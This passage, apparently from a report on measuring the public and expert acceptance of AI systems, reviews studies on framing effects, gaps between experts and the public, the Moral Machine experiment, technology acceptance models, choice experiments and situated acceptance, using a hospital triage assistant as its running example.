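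Respondents' ratings depended heavily on which case they saw first. When the switch came first, 24 percent gave switching and pushing the same moral rating, compared with 45 percent when pushing came first. The order affected philosophers no less than the other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26 percent to 56 percent when pushing came first.

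Wording mattered too. Respondents read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between a safe programme and a gamble. The safe programme would save 200 people for certain. The gamble had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Other respondents read an equivalent description in terms of how many would die. These are the shares who chose the gamble in the first such case they read:

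| Respondents | Wording in terms of deaths | Wording in terms of lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Half of the respondents had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. The delay and instructions did not reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems or self-reported expertise on them.

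The results come from a draft in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman marked some of the statistical analysis as tentative, but their earlier 2012 study also found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics. Both studies tested judgements of short puzzle cases. An ethics board can argue about one system for months, which may correct errors that fifteen seconds of reflection does not. Philosophers' general principles may also be steadier than their verdicts on cases. In 2012, order affected whether philosophers endorsed a well-known principle about causing harm as a means to an end, but the later experiment did not reproduce this effect.

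Still, the experiments suggest that training alone doesn't protect an ethics board from being swayed by presentation. A vendor can write that its assistant catches 97 of every 100 emergencies or that it misses three, and can put the shorter waits on the first page. Showing both wordings may be an easy precaution. When respondents judged a second disaster after reading a similar one with the opposite wording, the gap nearly disappeared, with 60 percent choosing the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 56 percent when it was about lives saved. A hospital could require both descriptions from every vendor and give them to patients as well, since nothing in these experiments suggests that laypeople are harder to sway.

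### How far experts and the public disagree about AI

The experts in most surveys about AI are computer scientists and engineers, not moral philosophers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person considered 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years, such as AI that runs companies, and rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true.

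Experts and the public tended to rate the same developments as more positive. The two groups' average ratings for the developments had a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. But experts gave higher ratings overall, averaging −4 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with −20 for the public. A correlation does not measure this kind of gap, and would have been 1 if experts had rated every development exactly 20 points above the public.

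Experts were not more positive about everything, as these ratings show:

| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | +50 | +4 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25 | −15 |
| destroys many jobs | +3 | −34 |
| knows everything about me | −63 | −47 |
| divides society | −78 | −40 |

Only about 25 experts rated each development, so the figures for individual developments are rough. The experts were also a convenience sample, younger than the public sample and about four-fifths male.

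On average, experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, which might reflect their technical knowledge. Perceived benefits also influenced experts' overall ratings about three times as much as perceived risks did, compared with about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make its risks count for less in experts' judgement. This could improve their judgement or lead them to give risks too little weight, and technical training doesn't teach them how much a risk to other people should count.

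The evidence is mixed on whether the public would agree with experts if it knew more. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research by Said and others in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

The gap looks wider in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But the two groups had similar views on controlling AI. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own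 lives, and majorities of both worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Pew surveyed experts and the public in 2024, and AI has advanced considerably since. Public opinion of it has not become more favorable. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited. In another report from June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Neither report includes a new survey of experts, so the current size of the gap between the two groups is unknown.

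*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, directly compared the values of the public and AI practitioners. It asked Americans to choose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. Three-quarters of a sample matched to the US census chose safety, and more than 60 percent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When asked about particular systems, practitioners also rated the values as less important on average.

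Jakesch and colleagues estimated that political leaning explained about 27 percent of the gap over fairness. Fifty-two percent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, against 26 percent of the public sample. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities, which suggests that the practitioners' concern for fairness did not come from their technical training, though they may well have been right to care about it. The survey could not show how they reasoned, so *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) followed it up with interviews.

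### Experts who disagree with each other

A hospital that wants experts to judge an AI system also has to decide which experts to ask. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies.

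Experts can disagree even when they look at the same thing. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 specialists about changes that make scientific images more attractive, such as better lighting or smoother data. The researchers illustrated fifteen kinds of change on a picture of a teapot. The specialists first rated how acceptable each change was if a human made it, and then if an AI system did.

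They found every kind of change less acceptable from AI. They had similar opinions of the human changes whatever their job, but they disagreed about the AI changes. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average ratings were:

| Professional role | Acceptability of changes made by AI |
|---|---|
| Scientists who use visualisations made by others | 2.31 |
| Visualisation researchers | 2.10 |
| Visualisation practitioners | 1.85 |
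| Scientists who create visualisations | 1.66 |

Each group had between 20 and 27 members, and Borkiewicz and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. If the pattern is real, it may be because people who make images know better how a small change can mislead a viewer, or because they dislike a tool that does their work. Either way, a journal would probably get more lenient rules for AI-altered images from a panel of scientists who use them than from the people who create them.

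### Whether a car should spare the young

Millions of people seem to disagree with an expert rule about driverless cars. Players of the Moral Machine game saw a car that could not stop and chose who should die. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, and found a strong preference for sparing the young over the old. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. Its rules do allow programming that reduces the number of injuries overall.

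There is a serious argument for the players' preference for sparing the young. A child who dies may lose seventy years of life, and an eighty-year-old perhaps ten. Favouring the young also differs from favouring one race or sex, because everyone is young at some time, so a lasting rule would give each person the same advantage in turn. If the test is whose individual objection is strongest, as it is for Scanlon, the child's might be. There is also a political argument, since Awad and colleagues did not think that policymakers had to follow the public but warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

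One argument for the commission's rule is that people have equal worth, so the state should not rank them by how long they will live. Murdering an old woman is no less a crime because she had few years left. A car that took age into account would also have to guess strangers' ages in a fraction of a second, and would sometimes kill someone because it guessed wrong.

The players' other choices make it hard to defer to them. They also tended to spare athletic people over overweight ones, and people of high social status over people of low status. Anyone who thinks carmakers should follow the players on age because so many of them agreed has to explain why carmakers shouldn't also follow them on status. A sensible answer is that years of life lost are morally relevant and social status isn't, but that answer depends on the reasons for each preference and not much on how many people hold it.

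The public and experts may also disagree less than it seems. Players had to choose between two outcomes and could not ask the car to ignore age. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered equal treatment as an option in a 2020 study, most people chose it. The players were also disproportionately young men, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

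On balance, the commission's rule is the better basis for a law because it doesn't depend on guessing ages and it protects people whom a majority may value less. But anyone can assess these reasons, and the commission's credentials add little to them. Someone who believes that a child has more to lose hasn't made an error that an expert could correct, and deserves a reply.

### Who chooses the experts

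The German commission included a former constitutional judge, philosophers and a bishop, but also executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A different minister could have chosen a different panel. The same is true of a hospital's ethics board, whose members may work for the hospital, and of the staff at AI companies who write the documents setting out how their own company's models should behave.

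Experts on AI often have something to gain from it. In the Pew survey, 76 percent of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without the owners' explicit consent. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners said yes, compared with 4 percent of the public. Loakman and Lin raise a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help practitioners' research and careers.

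The samples were small and partly recruited through social media, and 64 percent of the practitioners opposed the practice. Having an interest in the outcome, as writers who object to unpaid use of their books also do, doesn't make a judgement wrong. The danger is greater when everyone on a panel has the same interest, because nobody has a motive to look for mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues describe a related problem, in which members of a homogeneous group wrongly assume that most other people share their opinions.

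Defenders of experts can reply, correctly, that interested parties sway the public as well. Companies advertise, and most people learn about AI from news coverage that they have little means of checking. Brauner and colleagues cite work by Neri and Cozman, who argue that experts' public statements strongly influence which AI risks people worry about. If they are right, asking the public partly means asking the experts who appear on television. Asking more people does not help much, because mistakes tend to cancel out only when they are unrelated, and an advertising campaign pushes them all in the same direction.

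A hospital can ask the nine members of its ethics board who pays them, and replace anyone who consults for the vendor. It can't screen a whole city this way, but the vendor would have to persuade far more than nine people to win the city over.

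## Measuring acceptance with surveys and choice experiments

A hospital that wants to know what its nurses and local residents think of a triage assistant will probably begin with a questionnaire, which is cheap and reaches people who would never come to a public meeting. But the answers depend on what the hospital asks. A nurse may expect to use the assistant, think it should not exist, and still prefer it to the one another hospital bought. A questionnaire that asks about only one of these views would miss the other two.

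### Predicting who will use a system

Many questionnaires about new software derive from one that Davis (1989) published in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. His technology acceptance model starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is a person's belief that a system would help them do their job better, and perceived ease of use is the belief that operating it would take little effort. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis's (2023) review, *Technology Acceptance Model*, these beliefs determine whether a person intends to use the system, and that intention predicts acceptance. Researchers in this tradition usually take acceptance to mean use.

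In both of Davis's studies, usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease of use did, though ease of use also correlated with current use (0.45) and future use (0.59). His results suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because it makes a program seem more useful. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), he and two co-authors studied people's beliefs and behaviour over 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions, and the small effect of ease of use had weakened. Intentions correlated with use at 0.63, so they accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in use (0.63 squared).

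What people thought others wanted them to do had no effect on their intentions in that study. Later researchers doubted that this holds everywhere. In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight models, including Davis's, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which includes social pressure. It has four main constructs, which a hospital could turn into statements for its nurses to agree or disagree with:

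| Construct | Meaning | Possible statement for a triage nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system would help me do my job | "The assistant would help me find urgent patients sooner" |
| Effort expectancy | The system would be easy to use | "Learning to use the assistant would be easy for me" |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | "My head nurse thinks I should use the assistant" |
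| Facilitating conditions | I have the training, equipment and support I need | "Somebody can help me when the assistant fails" |

Performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence predict whether a person intends to use a system. Facilitating conditions predict use directly, since a nurse who intends to use the assistant can't if no computer is free. The strength of these links varies with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

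Questionnaires about AI are similar. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy asked people about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. Their statements included "Learning to use automotive AI would be easy for me" and, to measure intention, "Using automotive AI is something I would do in the future". They added statements about trust, such as the claim that these technologies "care about our well-being".

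A nurse could agree with every statement in the table and still think it wrong for a computer to rank sick people. She couldn't express that objection in the questionnaire, and her high score would correctly predict that she will use the assistant. The patient will never operate the assistant, so he can't even say whether learning to use it would be easy for him. A hospital that relied on the standard questionnaire would exclude patients by the way it worded the questions, before anyone had decided whether to consult them.

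This isn't a flaw for predicting use, which was Davis's aim, but some researchers think the models fit AI poorly even for that purpose. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Challenges the Foundations of Technology Acceptance Models*, Gourlay-Bertrand, Fleury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12,048 publications, 155 of them on the acceptance of AI, and found that the technology acceptance model and UTAUT still account for nearly 70 percent of studies. They argue that the models suit tools that stay the same and leave decisions to their users, whereas AI learns, adapts and takes part in decisions. A user's opinion of an AI system can therefore go out of date. For example, ChatGPT users who liked GPT-4o in March 2025 found a noticeably different model at the end of April.

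Gourlay-Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether trust, privacy and ethics are factors to add to the old models or the foundations of a new one. *Is it the end of the technology acceptance model*, a reflection on hotels and tourism, recommends adapting the model to the industry and culture and combining it with other methods.

Adding factors may well improve the predictions, but it would do little to capture the nurse's moral objection, because a model of this kind treats ethics as one more influence on use. Her objection would count only if it stopped her from using the assistant. If her job requires her to use it, the results would not show her objection.

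### Rating a hundred uses of AI

A more direct method is to ask people how acceptable they find a particular use of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States about 100 applications, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons. Each person judged 12 applications, so about 70 people judged each one. For each application, they reported their experience with it and ticked which of five qualities it had: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Then they rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

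Letting an AI system decide about launching nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01. Here are some of the applications in between, with the share of people who ticked each quality:

| Use of AI | Average rating | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering drugs | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |
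| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 | 16% | 70% | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |

Respondents rated triage slightly below the neutral point of 4 and employee monitoring above it. But they were rating monitoring in general, not as employees of a company about to introduce it.

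Eriksson and colleagues found that they could predict an application's average rating from the shares of people who ticked each quality. For applications used by organisations, the equation is:

rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

With the shares for triage, the equation gives 5.92 − 1.12 + 0.41 − 0.25 − 1.00 − 0.46, or about 3.5, which is close to the actual 3.75. The equation was fitted to data that included the triage rating, so this is not a hard test. For a harder one, Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation to 99 of the 100 applications, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every application. The predictions explained 91.4 percent of the variation in average ratings. Predictions from risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 percent, so people's objections to dishonesty, unnaturalness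 and lost accountability are not just worries about risk.

The 91.4 percent may not mean that the qualities explain the ratings, because someone who dislikes an application may tick "risky" and "unnatural" to justify the dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by separating the people who found an application acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, then averaging the two groups' views of its qualities, so that an unpopular application would not look risky merely because most of the people judging it were opponents. In this check, the strictest they ran, the five qualities predicted 46.6 percent of the variation.

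That is about half the original figure, but still a lot for five ticks on a list to explain. The check probably removes too much. Some opponents object to an application because they see more risk in it, and the averaging removes that difference too. So the perceived qualities probably explain between 46.6 and 91.4 percent.

In the same comparison, supporters and opponents largely agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which ones brought benefits (0.20). If this holds for triage, a hospital that presents only the assistant's safety may fail to address opponents' doubts about its benefits.

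A hospital can use the equation to find out what people are likely to object to, but not whether they are right. Unnaturalness has the largest coefficient for organisational uses, and 38 percent of people ticked it for AI triage, but something unnatural can still be acceptable, as ventilators are.

### Learning or getting used to it

People with more experience of AI tended to find its applications more acceptable. For experience with AI in general, the correlation was modest (0.22). For experience with a particular application, the typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. Applications that many people had experience with also tended to have high average ratings.

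Eriksson and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their results don't show whether opposition to AI will fade as people try it. People who already find an application acceptable are more likely to try it, which could explain the correlation between experience and acceptance. This explanation works less well for organisational uses, which people often encounter without choosing them, and the correlation was indeed lower there, although it did not disappear.

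If experience increases acceptance, the reason may be that people learn something, for example that the assistant catches emergencies they would have missed. Or they may just get used to it, as people get used to a noisy road. Their acceptance becomes better evidence that the assistant is acceptable only if they have learned something.

The five qualities mediated about 44 percent of the link between experience and acceptance. People with experience of an application saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. Some of this may be learning, but a nurse can also lower her estimate of a risk without learning anything true. If emergencies are rare and the assistant misses three in a hundred of them, she may work for months without seeing a miss. The fall in perceived unnaturalness looks more like habituation than learning, since it is hard to say what a person would discover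 about the assistant that made it more natural.

A hospital could test whether its nurses are learning about the assistant or getting used to it by asking them, before the launch and six months later, how many emergencies they think it misses, and comparing their answers with the records. If their acceptance rises, they are probably learning if their estimates also move towards the true rate, and probably getting used to the assistant if the estimates stay wrong.

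Mun and colleagues found another reason to distinguish between kinds of familiarity with AI. In their survey, people who often used generative AI were more accepting of AI uses, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting.

### Asking people for their reasons

A hospital can't tell from a rating of 3.75 what to change. Mun and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgement and say what would change their minds.

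About 59 percent of the answers on AI in professional roles were in favour of developing it, compared with 84 percent for personal uses. Support varied widely between professional roles, with about 83 percent in favour of developing an AI for IT support, 52 percent for an AI lawyer, and only 38 percent for an AI elementary school teacher.

The reasons also differed. People weighed costs and benefits in 91 percent of the explanations about IT support. Of the explanations about the teacher, 30 percent contained a rule, such as one participant's "a human touch is 100% necessary".

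When people described what would change their minds, 53 percent of the answers concerned how well the system works, 42 percent its effects on society, such as lost jobs, and 32 percent how people would use it. An answer could mention more than one of these. One participant would accept an AI that handles applications for government benefits if it "was only used to read and screen applications" and did not make decisions. Eriksson and colleagues' participants rated a similar use 3.59 on average, but that average would be less useful to a benefits office than the condition this participant gave.

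Open answers are slower to analyse, and Mun and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort them into categories. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 answers, though only moderately for some categories, so the percentages are approximate.

With other characteristics held constant, participants who were not men were about 15 percentage points less likely to want a use developed, and 24 points less likely for professional roles. People who had often experienced discrimination were about 18 points less likely to want AI developed for professional roles. Only 100 people judged the professional uses, and the analysis included so many characteristics that some differences will be due to chance. The result about discrimination still deserves attention, because people whom officials and employers have treated unfairly have reason to ask what happens when software takes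 over part of the job.

### When everything is important

People can also say how they want an AI system to behave. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, such as what tone to use or which requests to refuse. These instructions take precedence over what the user types, and most companies keep them confidential.

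Eighty-nine percent of respondents wanted at least some transparency about these instructions, including 21 percent who wanted it only in certain situations. But 73 percent accepted that publishing system prompts could create security risks, and 57 percent accepted that people might misuse them. Seventy-nine percent wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8 percent wanted to edit them without restriction. One person wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". More people preferred to set a few preferences or choose from ready-made options.

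A company could act on these answers by publishing its prompts, or a summary of them, and offering a menu of settings. The answers about values are harder to use, because respondents could rate every value highly without saying what they would give up for it. They rated the importance of thirteen values from 1 to 5. Privacy came first with an average of 4.72, but even the lowest-rated value averaged 3.32, between moderately and very important.

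The ranking also depended on the format. When Neumann and colleagues had respondents choose up to five values for particular kinds of instruction, freedom from bias overtook privacy, which fell to third.

### Making people choose

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. Because people have to choose, they can't call everything important. Economists and marketers use the method to find out, for example, how much more people would pay for a faster train.

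Carroll and colleagues ran a choice experiment on eleven principles from published AI guidelines, with 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. Each participant imagined either receiving AI-assisted medical treatment, applying for a bank loan assessed by an AI system, or taking a course taught by one. They then saw two AI systems side by side, each with four of the principles, and picked the one they would prefer. Everyone did this eleven times with new combinations.

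The analysis uses a logit model. Each principle has a coefficient, and a system's value *V* is the sum of the coefficients of its four principles. The probability that a person chooses system A over system B is:

*P*(A) = *e*^*V*(A) / (*e*^*V*(A) + *e*^*V*(B))

If the two systems have the same value, the probability is 50 percent. Solidarity was the baseline, with a coefficient of 0, and privacy had the highest coefficient, 0.2258. Suppose that both systems offer transparency, trust and dignity, and that A adds privacy while B adds solidarity. The shared principles cancel out, so only the difference of 0.2258 matters:

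*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.2258) = 1 / (1 + 0.798) ≈ 0.56

Replacing solidarity with privacy raises a system's chance of being chosen from 50 to about 56 percent. Even the most attractive combination of four principles (privacy, justice, transparency and trust) would be chosen over the least attractive (beneficence, freedom, sustainability and solidarity) only about 64 percent of the time.

The priorities shifted somewhat with the situation. In the medical one, the coefficient for avoiding harm roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.29. In the loan application, justice and fairness became the most important principle.

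These coefficients describe everyone together. Carroll and colleagues also used a statistical method, latent class analysis, that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choices. It produced four groups that differed a great deal:

| Group | Share of participants | Strongest preference | Coefficient | Chance of choosing it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 0.10 | 52% |
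| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness | 0.59 | 64% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 1.57 | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 2.08 | 89% |

The swap that raised the probability to 56 percent overall raised it to about 83 percent in the privacy-centric group. In the largest group, no principle had a coefficient above 0.10, so its members chose almost at random.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that members of this group trust institutions to oversee AI, which is possible because the description of responsibility included developers' legal liability for malfunctions. But people who click through eleven screens without reading them would also produce coefficients close to zero. The experiment had an attention check at the beginning, so it couldn't detect people who stopped paying attention later. Other members of the group may have cared about the principles but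 found it too hard to compare four on each side.

The model also fits the choices poorly. Its rho-squared, which is 0 for a model no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.027, and it rose only to 0.073 with the four groups. On a geometric average over the 9,119 choices, the basic model assigned a probability of about 51 percent to the system the person picked, and the model with four groups about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

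The coefficients may still be accurate, because an experiment with thousands of choices can reliably detect a small average preference. People did on the whole prefer privacy to solidarity. But the principles explain very little of why a particular person picked a particular system, which weakens Carroll and colleagues' case that companies should start from users' ethical preferences. A company that learns that privacy would win it six more customers in a hundred against a rival offering solidarity may decide that a lower price would win more.

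The participants also could not refuse both systems. A patient who didn't want any AI system involved in his treatment still had to pick one, and his choices would look like those of somebody who was happy with either. The experiment therefore shows which principles people prefer if there has to be an AI system, but not whether they accept having one.

### What people have in mind when they answer

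All of these studies record stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case. For many uses of AI, the people answering have little experience to draw on. Eriksson and colleagues' participants averaged 1.5 on a five-point scale of experience with AI triage, so most were judging the description "Using AI to triage patients in hospital emergency departments". The description leaves out whether a nurse can overrule the ranking, so one participant may have imagined an assistant like the hospital's, and another a machine that sends people home.

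Hypothetical choices also have no consequences. Carroll and colleagues warn that people who say they value privacy often keep using services that put it at risk. Those people may care less about privacy than they say, or they may see no real alternative. A survey can't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a reason to give privacy less weight.

Another problem with the choice experiment is that each principle had to fit into three short phrases. Justice and fairness was described as a design that aims at fairness, the prevention of bias, and the possibility of appealing against the AI system's decisions. Someone refused a loan by an AI system might care far more about the appeal than about the other two. Transparency included both simple explanations and public source code, which few patients would read. The coefficient of 0.1755 for justice covers all three of its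 phrases together, so a bank can't use it to decide whether to spend money on testing for bias or on hiring people to hear appeals.

The phrases were also all positive, so no system in the experiment violated privacy or discriminated against anyone. People may react much more strongly to losing something they take for granted than to seeing it on a list of features. The low weight of solidarity therefore does not show that they would tolerate a system whose developer mistreats its workers.

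Dorsch and Deroy randomly assigned 478 people to read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, and then described the driving systems using whichever word each person had read. The label made no difference to people's overall acceptance score or their intention to use such systems, but it changed the answers to two of eight questions. People who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to think that the systems would be easy to learn and that the systems cared about their well-being.

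The result on ease of learning was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and with eight questions, one such result could easily be due to chance. The result on well-being was clearer (*p* = 0.003), but the guidelines for trustworthy AI had stated that it "should care about ethical norms", so some participants may have been repeating what they had just read. On this evidence, a flattering label does little to make people want a product, although a vendor who asked only whether its AI "cares" about patients could get more favorable answers by changing the introduction.

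### Who answers and what an average hides

Most of these participants came from websites that pay people to take surveys. Eriksson and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by sex, age and politics, but matching by age doesn't add people who never go online. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, only 17 of the 228 German participants were 50 or older, so the sample poorly represents the people in a hospital waiting room. Its participants also had fairly positive attitudes to AI, averaging 5.35 on a seven-point scale. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 44 percent used AI at least once a day.

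Who takes part in a survey can change the result. Almost two-thirds of the first 390 usable responses that Dorsch and Deroy collected came from men. Women in the sample had more negative attitudes to automotive AI, so the imbalance would have made the cars look more popular. The researchers recruited more women to restore the balance.

Comparisons between countries need particular care. Carroll and colleagues recruited their Chinese participants through one website and everyone else through another, and the Chinese participants were more likely to fall into the group with almost no preferences. If people on one site answered more carelessly, all their coefficients would shrink, and a country could seem indifferent to ethics because of where the researchers recruited its respondents. But carelessness alone would not change the order of the principles, and privacy ranked first overall but about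 fifth in China, so there may well be a real difference in priorities. The experiment can't show how large it is.

Even with a perfect sample, an average rating can match almost nobody's opinion. Suppose a hundred people all rate the triage assistant at 4, or fifty find it completely acceptable and fifty completely unacceptable. The average is 4 in both cases, but the hospital has a serious conflict only in the second. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, differences between applications accounted for 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from chance. The equation that predicts average ratings so well is therefore much less useful for predicting what a hospital's next patient will think.

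In the choice experiment, avoiding harm ranked only fifth among the eleven principles overall, but it outweighed all the others for the 8 percent of participants in the safety-conscious group. That group was most common among people who had imagined medical treatment. A developer who looked only at the overall ranking might put avoiding harm behind transparency.

Researchers can avoid much of this by reporting how many people object strongly and who they are. Designers who want to drop any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly reject need that figure, which an average doesn't show. A hospital whose assistant scores 3.75 on average should count the people who answered 1, and ask them why, before it tells its board that the public is roughly neutral.

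## Finding out what people accept through use and deliberation

A questionnaire about a triage assistant covers only what its writers thought to ask, and most of the people who answer it have never seen the assistant. A hospital can also find out what people accept by studying what happens when nurses work with the assistant, or by inviting members of the public to help decide how the assistant should behave.

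### From expectations to real work

The French work psychologist Marc-Éric Bobillier Chaumon doubts that questionnaires about future use predict much. In *L’acceptation située des technologies dans et par l’activité* (2016), he cites reviews which found that people rarely use a system the way they had expected to.

He orders research on acceptance by stage, from first impressions to everyday use. Studies of social acceptability measure people's attitudes and intentions, usually before they have used a system. Studies of practical acceptability test how useful and easy to use the system is when people try it. Studies of situated acceptance examine how people use it in their real work, including what it lets them do, forces them to do and stops them from doing. All three are about what users think and do, so they are studies of acceptance, even though two have "acceptability" in their names.

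A nurse's opinion of a triage assistant could change with experience. She might like the idea and find the assistant easy to use in a training room, then turn against it in her second week of night shifts because she spends them explaining its rankings to angry relatives.

Bobillier Chaumon examines four dimensions of situated acceptance, which might look like this in the emergency department:

| Dimension | What researchers look for | What might turn a nurse against the assistant |
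|---|---|---|
| Individual | Mental and emotional strain | She has one more screen to check while patients interrupt her |
| Organisational | Who controls the work, and how much workers can decide | Her manager can see how often she overrules the ranking |
| Interpersonal | Effects on the team | Colleagues stop discussing doubtful cases because the list has already put them in order |
| Transpersonal | Skill, professional identity and recognition | She was known for spotting sick patients at a glance, and nobody asks her any more |

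A standard questionnaire would miss most of the last column. Bobillier Chaumon warns that researchers who rely on preset scales may dismiss a complaint because it doesn't fit any of them. He also thinks people often reject a technology to protect themselves or their team from a real loss. A manager who assumes that reluctant nurses need more training may therefore be overlooking a problem with the assistant.

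People also change a tool by using it. Nurses might ignore the ranking but accept the assistant because its list shows who has waited longest for pain relief, a use no designer planned.

Bobillier Chaumon goes on to say that a technology is acceptable, roughly, when people can adapt it to their work and it helps them develop their skills. This standard leaves out everyone who doesn't work with the system. An AI assistant could make nurses more skilled and respected but keep patients waiting longer. All four dimensions concern the nurses, so a hospital that studied only situated acceptance would learn almost nothing about its patients.

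Researchers have applied the same four dimensions to written reflections by 31 students who tried ChatGPT in a course activity in the winter of 2023–24. The students' views varied. Because the activity required them to use ChatGPT, their accounts are better evidence of how they coped with it than of whether they would have chosen it.

### Asking again after a trial

A cheaper method is to give people the same questionnaire before and after they try a system. *From acceptability assessment during design process to acceptance in real world* (Dridi, Couvent, Almasri and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study a robot that follows warehouse workers and carries their packages. Participants first collected ten orders with an ordinary trolley. They then learned to operate the robot by completing one order with it, and finally used it to collect ten more, seven of them with obstacles in its way.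 After each phase, they filled in a questionnaire based on an extended version of UTAUT.

Using the robot changed people's answers, mostly for the better, although some became more negative. The change matters more than its direction, because a company that asked people only before the trial would have recorded opinions that an hour or two of experience could overturn.

Dridi and colleagues also replaced the questionnaire's "neutral" option with "do not know how to answer". Participants chose this option more often for questions about working relationships and professional identity, which they could not judge from a short experiment. When the researchers scored these answers as neutral, as the original questionnaire would have, the overall result seemed very good and no longer showed what participants had been unable to judge.

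Suppose a hospital gives nurses a questionnaire about an AI system, with 20 questions scored from 1 to 7. The nurses give an average of 6 on 16 questions but can't answer the four about their team and profession. If the hospital scores those four as 4, the midpoint, the overall average is (16 × 6 + 4 × 4) / 20 = 5.6. The hospital would report strong acceptance without knowing anything about two of the four dimensions of acceptance, team and profession.

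Even a large improvement in a tool may not make people want it. In *Optimising acceptability using a user-centred design approach of a robotic software*, Boutrouille and Loup-Escande (2024) describe redesigning a program for controlling a robot arm at a French factory that makes electrical cabinets. Twenty operators tested the software, half using the old version and half the new one. Average satisfaction on a standard usability scale was 57.8 for the old version and 78 for the new one. Users of the new version also made fewer errors and felt much less frustrated, but their intention to use the software was not significantly higher.

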